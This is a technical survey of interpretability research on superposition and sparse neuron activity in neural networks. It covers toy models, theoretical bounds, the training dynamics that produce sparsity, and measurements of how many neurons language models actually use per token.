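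Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, to carry over from their toy models to real networks. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes, which they thought might be "too elegant to be true" outside the toy models.

### Storing features and computing with them

The first toy model only stores features and reads them back. Its middle layer has no nonlinearity, so it has no neurons of the kind found in a transformer's MLP. A useful network also has to compute new features from old ones.

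Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to compute absolute values. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to only one feature. With sparse features, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features, and many neurons became polysemantic. Often a neuron had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Its strongest activations would then appear to represent a single concept, while its weaker ones would reflect a mixture, much as researchers had reported for neurons in language models.

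The trained weights show that a network can manage interference by concentrating almost all of it on one feature, where another neuron can suppress it. Suppose a neuron reads feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If b = −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which gives the correct output of 1 for b and adds only 1/4 to a's output. If a = 1, the activation is 2, so a's output is again correct, but b's output receives a false signal of 4. A second neuron then suppresses b's output when a is active, and the final ReLU removes what is left.

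*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studied the harder task of computing the logical AND of every pair among m on/off features. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the simple solution needs 499,500 neurons, each representing one pair.

In their alternative, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. No single neuron identifies a pair, so testing whether features A and B are both active means averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

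For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then read both A and B. If only A and B are active, all of these neurons output 1, so their average output is 1. If only A and C are active, only the neurons in this group that also read C respond, and the average is about 0.1. So 10,000 neurons can do what would otherwise take half a million, although each reads about 100 unrelated features.

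Interference from other active features sets the limit. When A and five other features are active but B is not, the average is about 0.5, halfway between "absent" and "present". If each neuron reads half as many features, this error halves, but only a quarter as many neurons read both A and B, so keeping 100 of them takes 40,000 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a construction of this kind works when few features are active at once. If each input has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the construction needs about m^(2/3) neurons according to the paper's summary and about √m according to its theorem, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases. Those factors can be large. When each input has its own coordinate, the proof uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, where ε is the allowed error. For m = 1,000,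 (log m)⁸ alone is about five million, ten times what the simple solution needs. The results concern very large m and imply little about a layer of ordinary size.

They also prove that a suitable linear readout can extract all the pairwise ANDs from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. They offer this as evidence that real networks could easily come to compute in this way. The proof also means that finding a readable AND in a trained network is weak evidence that training put it there.

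*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computing features can require many more neurons than storing them. Storing m features can take as few as about log m neurons. For a broad class of tasks, computing m output features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters, and the paper describes networks that come close to both minimums. With the unknown constants set to one, a million features would take about 14 neurons to store and 3,700 to compute.

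A counting argument makes the larger figure plausible. There are m! ways to reorder m features, so specifying one of them takes roughly m log m bits, which the weights have to store. A layer with d inputs and d neurons has d² weights, so d has to be at least about the square root of m log m. Computing every pairwise AND is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to store which task was chosen. This is probably why Hänni and colleagues can do it with fewer neurons than this formula gives.

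All of these networks are theoretical designs. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* compares a handcrafted network with a trained one on the task of recognising valid pairs of first and last names. The handcrafted network solves the task by computing in superposition, while the trained network only partly uses this mechanism.

### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model to argue that superposition explains the curve's shape. The toy model has two regimes, and its features, like words, differ in how often they occur.

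In weak superposition, a network of width m stores only the m most frequent features, without interference, and drops the rest. Its loss depends on how common the dropped features are. For example, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, the total frequency of the dropped features is proportional to 1/√m, so a network has to be four times as wide to halve its loss. If the frequencies are proportional to 1/i² instead, doubling the width is enough.

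In strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlap between them. Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore halves this overlap, and the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of patterns in how often features occur. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* compares this prediction with four families of open language models and classifies them as being in strong superposition.

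The fit alone doesn't prove the mechanism, since weak superposition also gives 1/m if the feature frequencies happen to fall as 1/i². Strong superposition gives 1/m without that coincidence, but this explanation rests on simulations and geometry rather than a full mathematical solution of the toy model.

The same geometry affects how many features a realistic test needs. *how much superposition is there* concludes that 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, the size of one synthetic benchmark, overlap enough to resemble a real language model, even though the real model surely has far more features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, however many other directions there are, although adding features makes an unusually close pair more likely.

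*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) examines how loss falls with training time rather than model size. When a network has as many dimensions as features (1,024 of each in the paper's test), the rate of this fall depends on the statistics of the data, and the measured rates match the paper's formula. The paper treats superposition as a separate influence on the loss curves, important when width is the bottleneck, which it argues is the case in language models.

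### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

The width in these scaling results is the width of the residual stream, so they don't show whether a transformer's MLP neurons are also in superposition. Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, expects a typical transformer to compress features into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). The claim covers only well-trained networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere.

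The first of Linsefors's four reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The AND example shows how this could happen. A readout there can tolerate only a few other active features, even when the inputs are clean. If the inputs come from a crowded residual stream, each neuron also picks up false signals from features it isn't meant to read and passes them to the next layer.

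Second, the residual stream needs compression much more. For example, a transformer with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each has about 524,000 neurons, or 128 for every dimension of the stream that carries their outputs between layers. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their outputs would have to overlap in the stream.

Evidence of this crowding also appears in a trained model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that exist between two features only because both use the same low-dimensional stream, and that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found in a toy model that a connection's effect on the loss predicts whether it belongs to the circuit the network was trained to implement. Turner and colleagues extend this work to a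 one-layer transformer, scoring each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps.

Linsefors's third reason is that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. As a theoretical counterpoint, Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers to their construction and prove that a network with d neurons per layer can then imitate sparse logical circuits about d^1.5 wide, even very deep ones. But this proves only that correction is possible for very large networks with on/off features. It doesn't show that correction is worth the neurons it uses, which could have been computing something else.

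The fourth reason is an empirical result from VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD found fewer live subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons held many more mechanisms than their own number, we would expect it to find more. This evidence is weaker if VPD misses rare mechanisms or merges several into one, since either would also lower the count.

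Linsefors takes up the obvious objection that language models know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an MLP can do this by constructing its weights directly, without training. The resulting MLP stores F facts in about F log F parameters, the best rate that information theory allows. A layer with 16,384 neurons and a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 134 million weights, so with constants set to one, it could store about six million facts.

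This makes the objection weaker than it looks. The number of weights limits how many facts the layer can store, and a fact doesn't need its own feature. The neurons that help recall one athlete's sport might each represent something broader, such as basketball or a common first name, and help recall thousands of other facts. But if "this athlete plays basketball" counts as a feature, then the layer computes more features than it has neurons, which is superposition by the usual definition. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a feature. Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

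Measurements on real neurons bear on the post, which is dated November 27, 2026. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits Linsefors's view but doesn't rule out superposition, because features that share a neuron in the toy models are also rarely active together. A better test is whether the same neuron contributes unrelated concepts on different inputs.

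### What the toy models take for granted

In all these models, the researchers choose the features and how often each is active. The results therefore show how sparse features would affect a network, but can't show that real data have sparse features. The usual training task also rewards reconstructing every feature, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and can discard any input information that doesn't help.

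Elhage and colleagues found their toy model consistent with the polysemantic neurons that researchers had seen in real networks. This is only weak evidence that superposition explains those neurons, because they could have other causes. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early cases, which were found in an image network.

Elhage and colleagues offer an informal argument for sparsity in real data. Language models know about people of modest fame, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Storing a feature that rare in superposition would add very little error. But other properties of text, such as the past tense, are common. In the two-feature calculation, giving one feature a dimension to itself already works better at a frequency of 40%.

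## Training: what pushes networks towards sparse activity

The toy models' inputs were sparse by design. Ordinary training doesn't build in sparsity this way, but it allows sparse activity, because many different settings of the weights would usually predict about equally well. A training procedure's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias, and most explanations of sparse activity are claims about this bias.

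Before training, about half of a ReLU network's neurons are active on any input, because a neuron with random weights is as likely to compute a negative sum as a positive one. An explanation of sparse activity has to account for the drop from about half to a few percent.

### Weight decay and small initial weights

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In a linear model, this penalty makes weights small but almost never zero. It works differently in a ReLU network because each neuron has weights in two layers.

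A neuron contributes a·ReLU(w·x) to the next layer, where w is the list of its incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged, but it does change the penalty, ½(a² + ‖w‖²). Since (|a| − ‖w‖)² can't be negative,

½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|‖w‖,

with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. For example, a neuron with a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2 has a penalty of 34. Rescaling both to 4 gives a neuron that does the same job for a penalty of 16, which is the product of 8 and 2. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) presents the general result as the neural balance theorem.

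When every neuron is balanced in this way, the total penalty is the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the neurons. If we call |a|‖w‖ a neuron's strength, this sum is the L1 norm of the strengths. An L1 penalty pushes weak neurons towards zero as strongly as it pushes strong ones. Cutting a strength from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.01, the same as cutting it from 1.02 to 1.01. A squared penalty would fall by only 0.0003 in the first case, so it would put very little pressure on weak neurons. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) extends the equivalence to any layer of a deep network with such neurons, under the name "secret sparsity of weight decay".

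The push towards sparsity can be stronger than that of an L1 penalty. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) proves that L1 penalties on both layers of a two-layer network amount to a square-root penalty on the neurons. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that in a network of many parallel subnetworks, each with L layers, weight decay penalises each subnetwork's strength raised to the power 2/L. With four layers, one subnetwork of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two of strength ½ have a total penalty of about 1.41, so concentrating the strength in one subnetwork lowers the penalty.

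All of this favours having few neurons overall, which is different from having few active neurons per input. For example, a network with 100 neurons can compute |x| with just two of them, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and set the other 98 to zero. On any input except zero, half of the working neurons are active, the same share as in a random network. Counting the 98 dead neurons lowers the share to 1%, so a measurement of sparse activity means little without a check for dead neurons.

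The equivalence also describes the best solution, which training may not reach. According to *PathProx* (2022), gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions that exist in theory. The paper proposes a different algorithm that tends to find them.

Starting from very small weights has a similar effect even without weight decay. Each neuron has to grow and change direction a lot to fit the data, and many end up pointing in the same few directions. When the weights start large, a tiny relative change in each is enough to fit the data, so the neurons stay about as varied as they were at random. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, found that a very wide network trained from small weights behaves like one whose number of neurons is at most proportional to the number of training examples. *Weight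 Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies two-layer networks with a single number as input, where the weights start large and weight decay acts on all of them, and analyses their training in three stages.

### The lazy neuron study

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained two transformers with ReLU neurons, the language model T5 and the image classifier ViT, and counted the nonzero activations in their MLP blocks for each input. In T5-Base, which has 3,072 neurons per block, the share of active neurons fell from about 50% at the start of training to an average of 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per token. The final share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. The base-sized ViT averaged 6.3%.

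They also varied the model's depth and width separately. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active. No layer in the shallower models was that sparse. Widening the blocks lowered the percentage of neurons that were active but raised the number. inneratom-ai reported the same pattern in more recent language models.

Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 was active over 409,600 tokens. Every neuron was active at least occasionally, so dead neurons don't explain the sparsity. A few were active about half the time, and 93.5% were active on less than a tenth of the tokens.

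The most informative experiments removed the structure from the data. Li and colleagues trained ViTs on three altered datasets.

| Training data | Active neurons after training |
|---|---|
| Real images with random labels | Under 10% in every layer |
| Images of random pixels | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random images with random labels, never repeated | Near 10–20% in the middle layers, and fewer in the first four layers than with real data |

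The third dataset tests whether sparsity appears because a large network has spare capacity once it has memorised its training set. No image appeared twice, so there was nothing to memorise, yet activity still fell far below 50%. The data affected how sparse each layer became, but sparse activity appeared even without natural structure in the images. A network trained on random pixels has no concepts to learn, so we cannot tell from sparse activity alone whether the active neurons stand for anything.

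Li and colleagues suggest that gradients early in training push networks towards sparse activity. Suppose a neuron with positive activation a feeds a single output through a weight v, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is y. The loss is ½(va − y)². Its slope with respect to a is v(va − y), which equals a − vy because v² = 1. Averaged over the two signs of v, the slope is a, which is positive whatever the target is, so reducing the activation reduces the loss on average. This happens because a neuron's contribution to the output before training is essentially noise, which adds to the error.

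The proof applies to the last layer of neurons at the start of training, under either squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. After the first update, the output weights depend on the labels, so the averaging argument no longer works. In the T5 runs, however, the share of active neurons kept falling for some time before levelling off.

### Weights that drift negative

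*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to every layer and proposes how the early push could have a lasting effect. The gradient of a weight is the activation it multiplies times the slope of the loss at the neuron it feeds. ReLU activations are never negative, so if the slope is positive on average, the gradient tends to be positive too, and gradient descent tends to lower the weight. Lower weights make the next layer's sums more negative, which switches more neurons off.

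Their experiments fit this account. The first layer's weights didn't drift, as expected for a layer whose raw inputs can be negative. The weights in later layers drifted downwards even when both inputs and targets were random numbers. The drift also appeared, more weakly, with GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions similar to ReLU. After training with ReLU, 70.8% of the sums were negative in a simple MLP, 79.8% in an image transformer and 89.0% in GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters.

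The exception was ResNet-18, an image network, where only 43.6% were negative. It uses batch normalization, which subtracts each neuron's average just before the ReLU. Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that centring stops the drift, and that most recent open language models are exposed to it because they use RMSNorm, which rescales activations without centring them. But in their simple MLP, the share of negative sums was nearly the same with RMSNorm (68.4%) as with LayerNorm (68.6%), which does subtract an average. This makes their conclusion less certain, and where the centring happens and what it averages over may matter more than whether it happens.

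### Gradient noise and large steps

Most networks train with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from one example or a small batch. These estimates are noisy, and the step size determines how much the noise changes the weights.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied training with steps too large for the network to settle. The weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and the loss stays roughly constant. The noise in SGD grows with the loss, so it remains strong. They show that SGD is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole training set with random errors added to the labels, whose size depends on the current loss.

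The noise in each weight is proportional to how strongly the network's outputs depend on that weight. This multiplicative noise tends to shrink the quantities it acts on. For example, if a quantity rises or falls by 50% with equal probability at every step, its expected value stays the same. But one rise and one fall together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it approaches zero in almost every run.

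In a ReLU network, the output depends on a neuron's weights only for inputs that activate it. Reducing that dependence therefore means activating the neuron on as few training examples as possible, while the gradient preserves the activity needed to fit the data. Unlike the weight-decay argument, this one directly concerns activity on each input.

The argument has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input coordinate by two trainable weights and add up the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for other networks. They first tested it on a diagonal network with 200 coordinates, using only 80 training examples and a correct rule that depended on 20 of the coordinates. The longer they kept the step size large, the sparser the learned rule was and the better it did on new data. Training with large steps but without the noise generally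 failed to find the sparsest rule.

The next experiment used a deep image network, DenseNet-100, without weight decay, so weight decay couldn't have caused any sparsity. In the network's last block, 50–60% of activations counted as active after training with small steps and 10–20% after training with large ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

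Because the experimenters set the step size, these runs show that it affects sparsity. But the sparsity measure counts neurons as one if their activations have a correlation of 0.95 or more, so some of the drop could come from neurons duplicating each other rather than becoming inactive. Andriushchenko and colleagues also leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error or whether large steps produce both.

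### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The noise in SGD tends to knock networks out of sharp minima, so many researchers expect training to end in flat ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, connect this to sparsity with an exact equation. In its simplest form, for a ReLU network that processes one token, it is

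number of active neurons = F / (average of g²‖x‖² over active neurons).

Both sides of the equation are averages over the training set. Here x is the input to the MLP block, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's activation, and F is the total squared gradient of the block's incoming weights. The equation holds because an inactive ReLU neuron has no gradient on its incoming weights, while an active one has the gradient g·x, whose squared length is g²‖x‖². If F is 300 and the average active neuron contributes 3, then 100 neurons are active. Peng and colleagues prove that F also equals a sum of flatness measures, where a lower value means a flatter minimum. With several tokens, the equation applies to a modified network that has a separate copy of the weights for each token.

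The equation holds for every ReLU network, dense or sparse, so it explains sparsity only if something makes the ratio fall during training. In ViTs trained on two image datasets, F rose but the denominator rose faster, so the ratio fell. Measured by F, the minimum became less flat as activity became sparser. Flatness could still contribute to sparsity by limiting how much F rises, but the measurements don't show this.

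Peng and colleagues also changed the training setup to lower the ratio, and achieved a relative improvement in sparsity at inference of at least 36% on both ImageNet-1K and C4, a text dataset. One of their three changes was a new activation function, so we can't attribute the whole gain to flatness.

With ReLU, zero output and zero slope always occur together. To separate them, Peng and colleagues trained ViTs with activation functions that have a flat stretch at a height of 1.6 or −1.6. In most of the deep MLP blocks, at least 70% of the activations ended up on the flat stretch, where the slope is zero but the output isn't. So training seems to favour neurons that don't respond to small changes in their input, and with ReLU these are the neurons that output zero. This doesn't fit well with the idea that training simply pushes activations down. However, the experiment also included another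 of the changes meant to promote sparsity, which may have exaggerated the effect.

### Noise in the inputs

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that adding random noise to a network's inputs makes its activations sparse. The effect appeared across many tasks, datasets, architectures and nonlinearities.

Bricken and colleagues explain this sparsity by three implicit loss terms, which are penalties that are not written into the objective but appear in the average loss when there is noise. As a simplified case, suppose a network has to reconstruct a clean image from a noisy one, and the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Each active neuron reads the image along one direction of length 1 and writes the result back along the same direction, and the neurons' directions are all at right angles. The noise passed on by each active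 neuron then adds σ² to the expected squared error, while silent neurons pass on none. With 100 active neurons the noise adds 100σ², and with 10 it adds 10σ². In this simplified case, the noise acts exactly like a penalty on L0, the number of active neurons, applied separately to each input.

If active neurons read and write along similar directions, their noise adds up, and this overlap raises the training loss. Noise can also switch a neuron on or off by pushing it across its threshold, an effect Bricken and colleagues list on their conference poster.

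The same arithmetic suggests that a neuron reduces the error only if its feature varies more than the noise does, because reconstructing a feature adds σ² of error from noise, while ignoring it adds error equal to the feature's own variance. This agrees with the finding that neurons trained with noise fire rarely and specialise in high-variance features of the data. When the network was trained to reconstruct noisy photographs, its neurons also developed receptive fields like those of biological neurons. Olshausen, one of the paper's authors, had needed an explicit sparsity penalty to get similar patterns in 1996.

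Peng and colleagues object that standard training doesn't add noise of this kind. Li and colleagues' T5 and ViT models became sparse without it, so input noise is sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. Interference between features in superposition is also a form of noise, and it could have a similar effect inside the later layers.

### Sparse structure in the data

The random-data experiments show that activity can become sparse when the data have no structure, but they don't show what the structure of real data adds. Tomasini and Wyart (2024) address this question in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, using an artificial dataset called the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model.

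Each example starts from a class label, such as "dog". The label expands into s high-level features in order, each of these expands into s lower-level ones, and so on for L levels. At each step, there are m equally good expansions, which Tomasini and Wyart call synonyms. They then add s₀ blank positions for every informative one, so that an informative feature can shift slightly without changing the label. Similarly, a sketch of a dog made of a few lines still shows a dog if the lines move slightly.

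With s = 2, s₀ = 1 and L = 3, an input has 64 positions, of which 8 carry information. This sparsity is in the input and comes from how the data are generated.

The main question is how many training examples a network needs. For a network that looks at local patches and has separate weights for each patch, the number grows roughly as

s^(L/2) × (s₀ + 1)^L × (number of classes) × m^L.

For a convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position, the factor (s₀ + 1)^L becomes (s₀ + 1)², and s^(L/2) becomes a constant. Adding blanks makes the task harder if everything else stays the same. With L = 3, going from no blanks to one blank per feature multiplies the required data by 8 in the first network and by 4 in the convolutional one.

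For inputs of a fixed size, however, more blanks usually make the task easier, because fewer levels fit into the input. An input of 64 positions with s = 2 can hold six levels without blanks or three levels with one blank per feature. If m = 10, then by the formula the six-level task requires about 350 times as many examples as the three-level task.

Tomasini and Wyart also tested what the hidden layers had learned. They swapped synonyms in an input, or shifted its features within the allowed range, and measured how much the second layer's activations changed. Both kinds of sensitivity disappeared at about the amount of training data the network needed to learn the task. Their explanation is that every version of a hidden feature has the same correlation with the label. With enough data, this correlation can be distinguished from chance, and gradient descent can group the versions together.

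The model offers a reason for hidden layers to represent the latent variables behind the data, but it doesn't predict how many neurons are active, and Tomasini and Wyart didn't count them. It complements the lazy neuron study: training may produce sparse activity on any data, while the structure of the data determines what the active neurons respond to. So far, the evidence for this role of data structure comes from artificial data. Tomasini and Wyart point out that testing their prediction on real images would require a way to swap the synonyms in a photograph.

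### When sparse features hurt

If training favours sparse features, it's tempting to conclude that they are good for the network. Petrini and colleagues show that they can make it worse. They compared two ways of training fully connected networks, in which every neuron reads the whole input. In the feature regime, the neurons move a lot and end up in a few directions. In the kernel regime, they barely move from their random starting directions. (Researchers also call this lazy training, which has nothing to do with lazy neurons.)

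The simplest example is a function that is constant on a circle. An even spread of neurons in all directions can represent it smoothly. A few neurons can fit it at the training points, but each ReLU has a kink, so the result is uneven between those points.

Petrini and colleagues calculated how fast the error falls with the number of training examples, n, for smooth target functions on a sphere. In five dimensions, with a sufficiently smooth target, the error falls as n^(−1.75) in the feature regime and as n^(−2.5) in the kernel regime. Ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 56 in the feature regime and 316 in the kernel regime. Their derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations agreed with the predicted rates. For rough targets, the two regimes do equally well.

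The same ordering held on three standard image datasets, where fully connected networks did better when they didn't learn features. The networks that did learn features were also more sensitive to slight warping of the image, which rarely changes what a picture shows. Sparsity here means having few distinct neurons overall, as with weight decay, so these results don't show that having few active neurons per input is harmful.

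Other work looks at activity per input, with mixed results. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) found that sparsity rises shortly before test loss begins to rise, and that networks penalised for being sparse could train for a very long time without overfitting. In the DenseNet experiments, by contrast, sparser networks had lower test error. Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations in each block of a ViT, which made it more robust to wrong training labels with almost no loss of accuracy.

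The amount of sparsity may explain some of this disagreement. Shvetsov and colleagues compared 79 combinations of model and sparsity level and found that performance was nearly flat up to about 70% zeros, then dropped sharply. The threshold depended on the architecture, and GPT-nano was almost unaffected up to 91%. It also matters whether the learned features suit the task. Feature learning helps convolutional networks on the same images where it hurts fully connected ones, and Petrini and colleagues say this success has not yet been sufficiently explained. The later model by Tomasini and Wyart offers a partial explanation, in which a network becomes insensitive to small shifts by learning the right features.

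### Gated transformers

Most current language models have replaced ReLU with a gated design called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU block computes its neurons' activations as

(x W_up) ⊙ SiLU(x W_gate),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number, so it is close to ReLU but almost never exactly zero. For a gate value of −3, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives −0.14. If the other factor is 2, the neuron's activation is −0.28.

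*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that 85.7% of activations are exactly zero with squared ReLU, while almost none are with SwiGLU. Many SwiGLU activations are still unimportant, since removing the weakest half raised the loss only from 2.637 to 2.640. Removing the weakest 80% raised it to 2.706.

The activation function has a large effect on sparsity even when nothing else changes. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using ReLU, GELU or SiLU. They performed about equally well, but the ReLU version was much sparser. Switching to ReLU late in training can also produce sparsity. *Stochastic activations* (2025) used SiLU for most of the training and ReLU for the last 5–10% of the steps, and the model quickly recovered from the switch and became sparse.

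Shvetsov and colleagues saw something similar in image networks. They trained the networks with GELU and then fine-tuned them with ReLU for one pass through the data. Between 55% and 74% of activations became zero, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The share of negative sums changed little, so most of the sums that ReLU set to zero must already have been negative under GELU, which turns negative sums into small nonzero values.

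*Sparsing Law* (2024) fitted curves to models of several sizes and found that ReLU models become sparser with more training data, while SiLU models become less sparse. *BitSparse* (2026) measured a rapid rise from about 50% zeros to 82% during the training of a squared-ReLU model with 162 million parameters. It also found 93% zeros in a finished model with 8 billion parameters.

A few neurons also become much more important than the rest during training. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, through ten checkpoints between about 1 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. It estimated each neuron's effect on the loss with a score that combined the neuron's activation and gradient. By the end, the top 1% of neurons held 71.7% of the total score in the median layer, and this share ranged from 33% to 94% across layers. The membership of this top group didn't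 settle until fairly late in training. These scores cover a whole sample of text, so they show that few neurons matter overall, but a different set might still matter for each token.

Individual behaviours can also come to depend on fewer neurons during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked one grammatical behaviour in the Pythia models, which aren't gated. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the number of neurons responsible for half of the effect fell from 555 at the first checkpoint measured to 31 at the last, with a low of 21 in between. Later sets of neurons were mostly subsets of earlier ones, as if training had pruned an initial solution that used more neurons than it needed.

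By at least one measure, sparsity can rise and then fall during training. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) tracked the share of a transformer's activation energy in its largest coordinates over 5,000 training steps. The share rose from about 0.275 to 0.315 in the first 1,400 steps, while the model was learning the task, and then declined although accuracy stayed high. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies look at one form of sparsity and that there is still no systematic account for modern models.

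### Which causes have evidence at scale

The best causal evidence at scale is for the activation function, because it was the only thing that differed between the runs in the 1.3-billion-parameter experiment. But it mainly determines whether weak activations become exact zeros, and it doesn't explain why so many of the sums it receives are negative.

The early gradient and the resulting drift are the most plausible explanation for this sparsity. They require no special data, added noise or weight decay, and they account for the sparse activity of networks trained on random pixels. However, the theorem covers only the start of training, and the largest language model in the drift experiments has 124 million parameters. The sparsity of larger ReLU models is consistent with drift, but showing that drift causes it would require an experiment that prevents drift in such a model.

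The step-size experiments are also causal and use deep networks, but those networks classify small images. Language models usually train with Adam instead of plain SGD, so the argument about multiplicative noise may not apply to them unchanged. Experiments clearly show that adding noise to the inputs affects sparsity, but it's doubtful that ordinary training contains enough such noise to matter. The flat-minimum account has been tested on larger datasets, but those tests don't isolate the effect of flatness.

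Of the proposed causes of sparse activity, weight decay and small initialisation have the clearest mathematical theory but the least evidence from large networks. Most of the results linking them to sparsity come from networks with one hidden layer, and these results predict that a network will use few neurons overall. Large language models show nearly the opposite pattern, using a great many neurons but activating only some of them on each token.

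## Counting active neurons in trained language models

The number of neurons a language model uses on a token depends on whether a neuron counts as used whenever its activation is nonzero, or only when removing that activation would make the model's predictions worse.

### Exact zeros

*BitSparse* found a 93% share of zeros in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model. The share was very stable, averaging at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text.

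A count of zero activations can include dead neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained ReLU models with an L1 penalty on their activations, and classed a neuron as dead if it stayed at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. At the paper's recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of the neurons were dead. If 5% of all activations are nonzero and 30% of the neurons are dead, excluding the dead neurons raises the share active on a typical token only from 5% to 7.1%.

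### Switching off the weakest neurons

Counting zeros doesn't work for SwiGLU neurons, which almost never output exactly zero. The smoothness of SiLU only partly explains this. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) cites work that switched existing models to ReLU during fine-tuning and found much lower sparsity in gated models than in ungated ones. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that the two numbers a SwiGLU neuron multiplies can each be positive or negative, and that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

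The usual alternative is ablation. For each token, the researcher keeps the k activations in a layer with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and continues the forward pass. The rise in loss on ordinary text measures the combined effect of removing those activations.

The loss usually rises gradually as more activations are removed, so the count of active neurons depends on how large a rise the researcher accepts. In the SwiGLU model from *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, removing the weakest 70% of activations raised the loss by 0.9%, and removing the weakest 80% raised it by 2.6%. A researcher could defend either 30% or 20% as the share of activations the model needs.

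Tigges and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP block consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When they kept the strongest 320 neurons and removed the other 92.2%, the loss rose by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

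### How large is a 2.9% rise?

Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers insert an SAE into a language model, the loss may rise by only a small percentage, yet the model often does only as well as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. This happens because language models improve slowly as developers use more computing power to train them.

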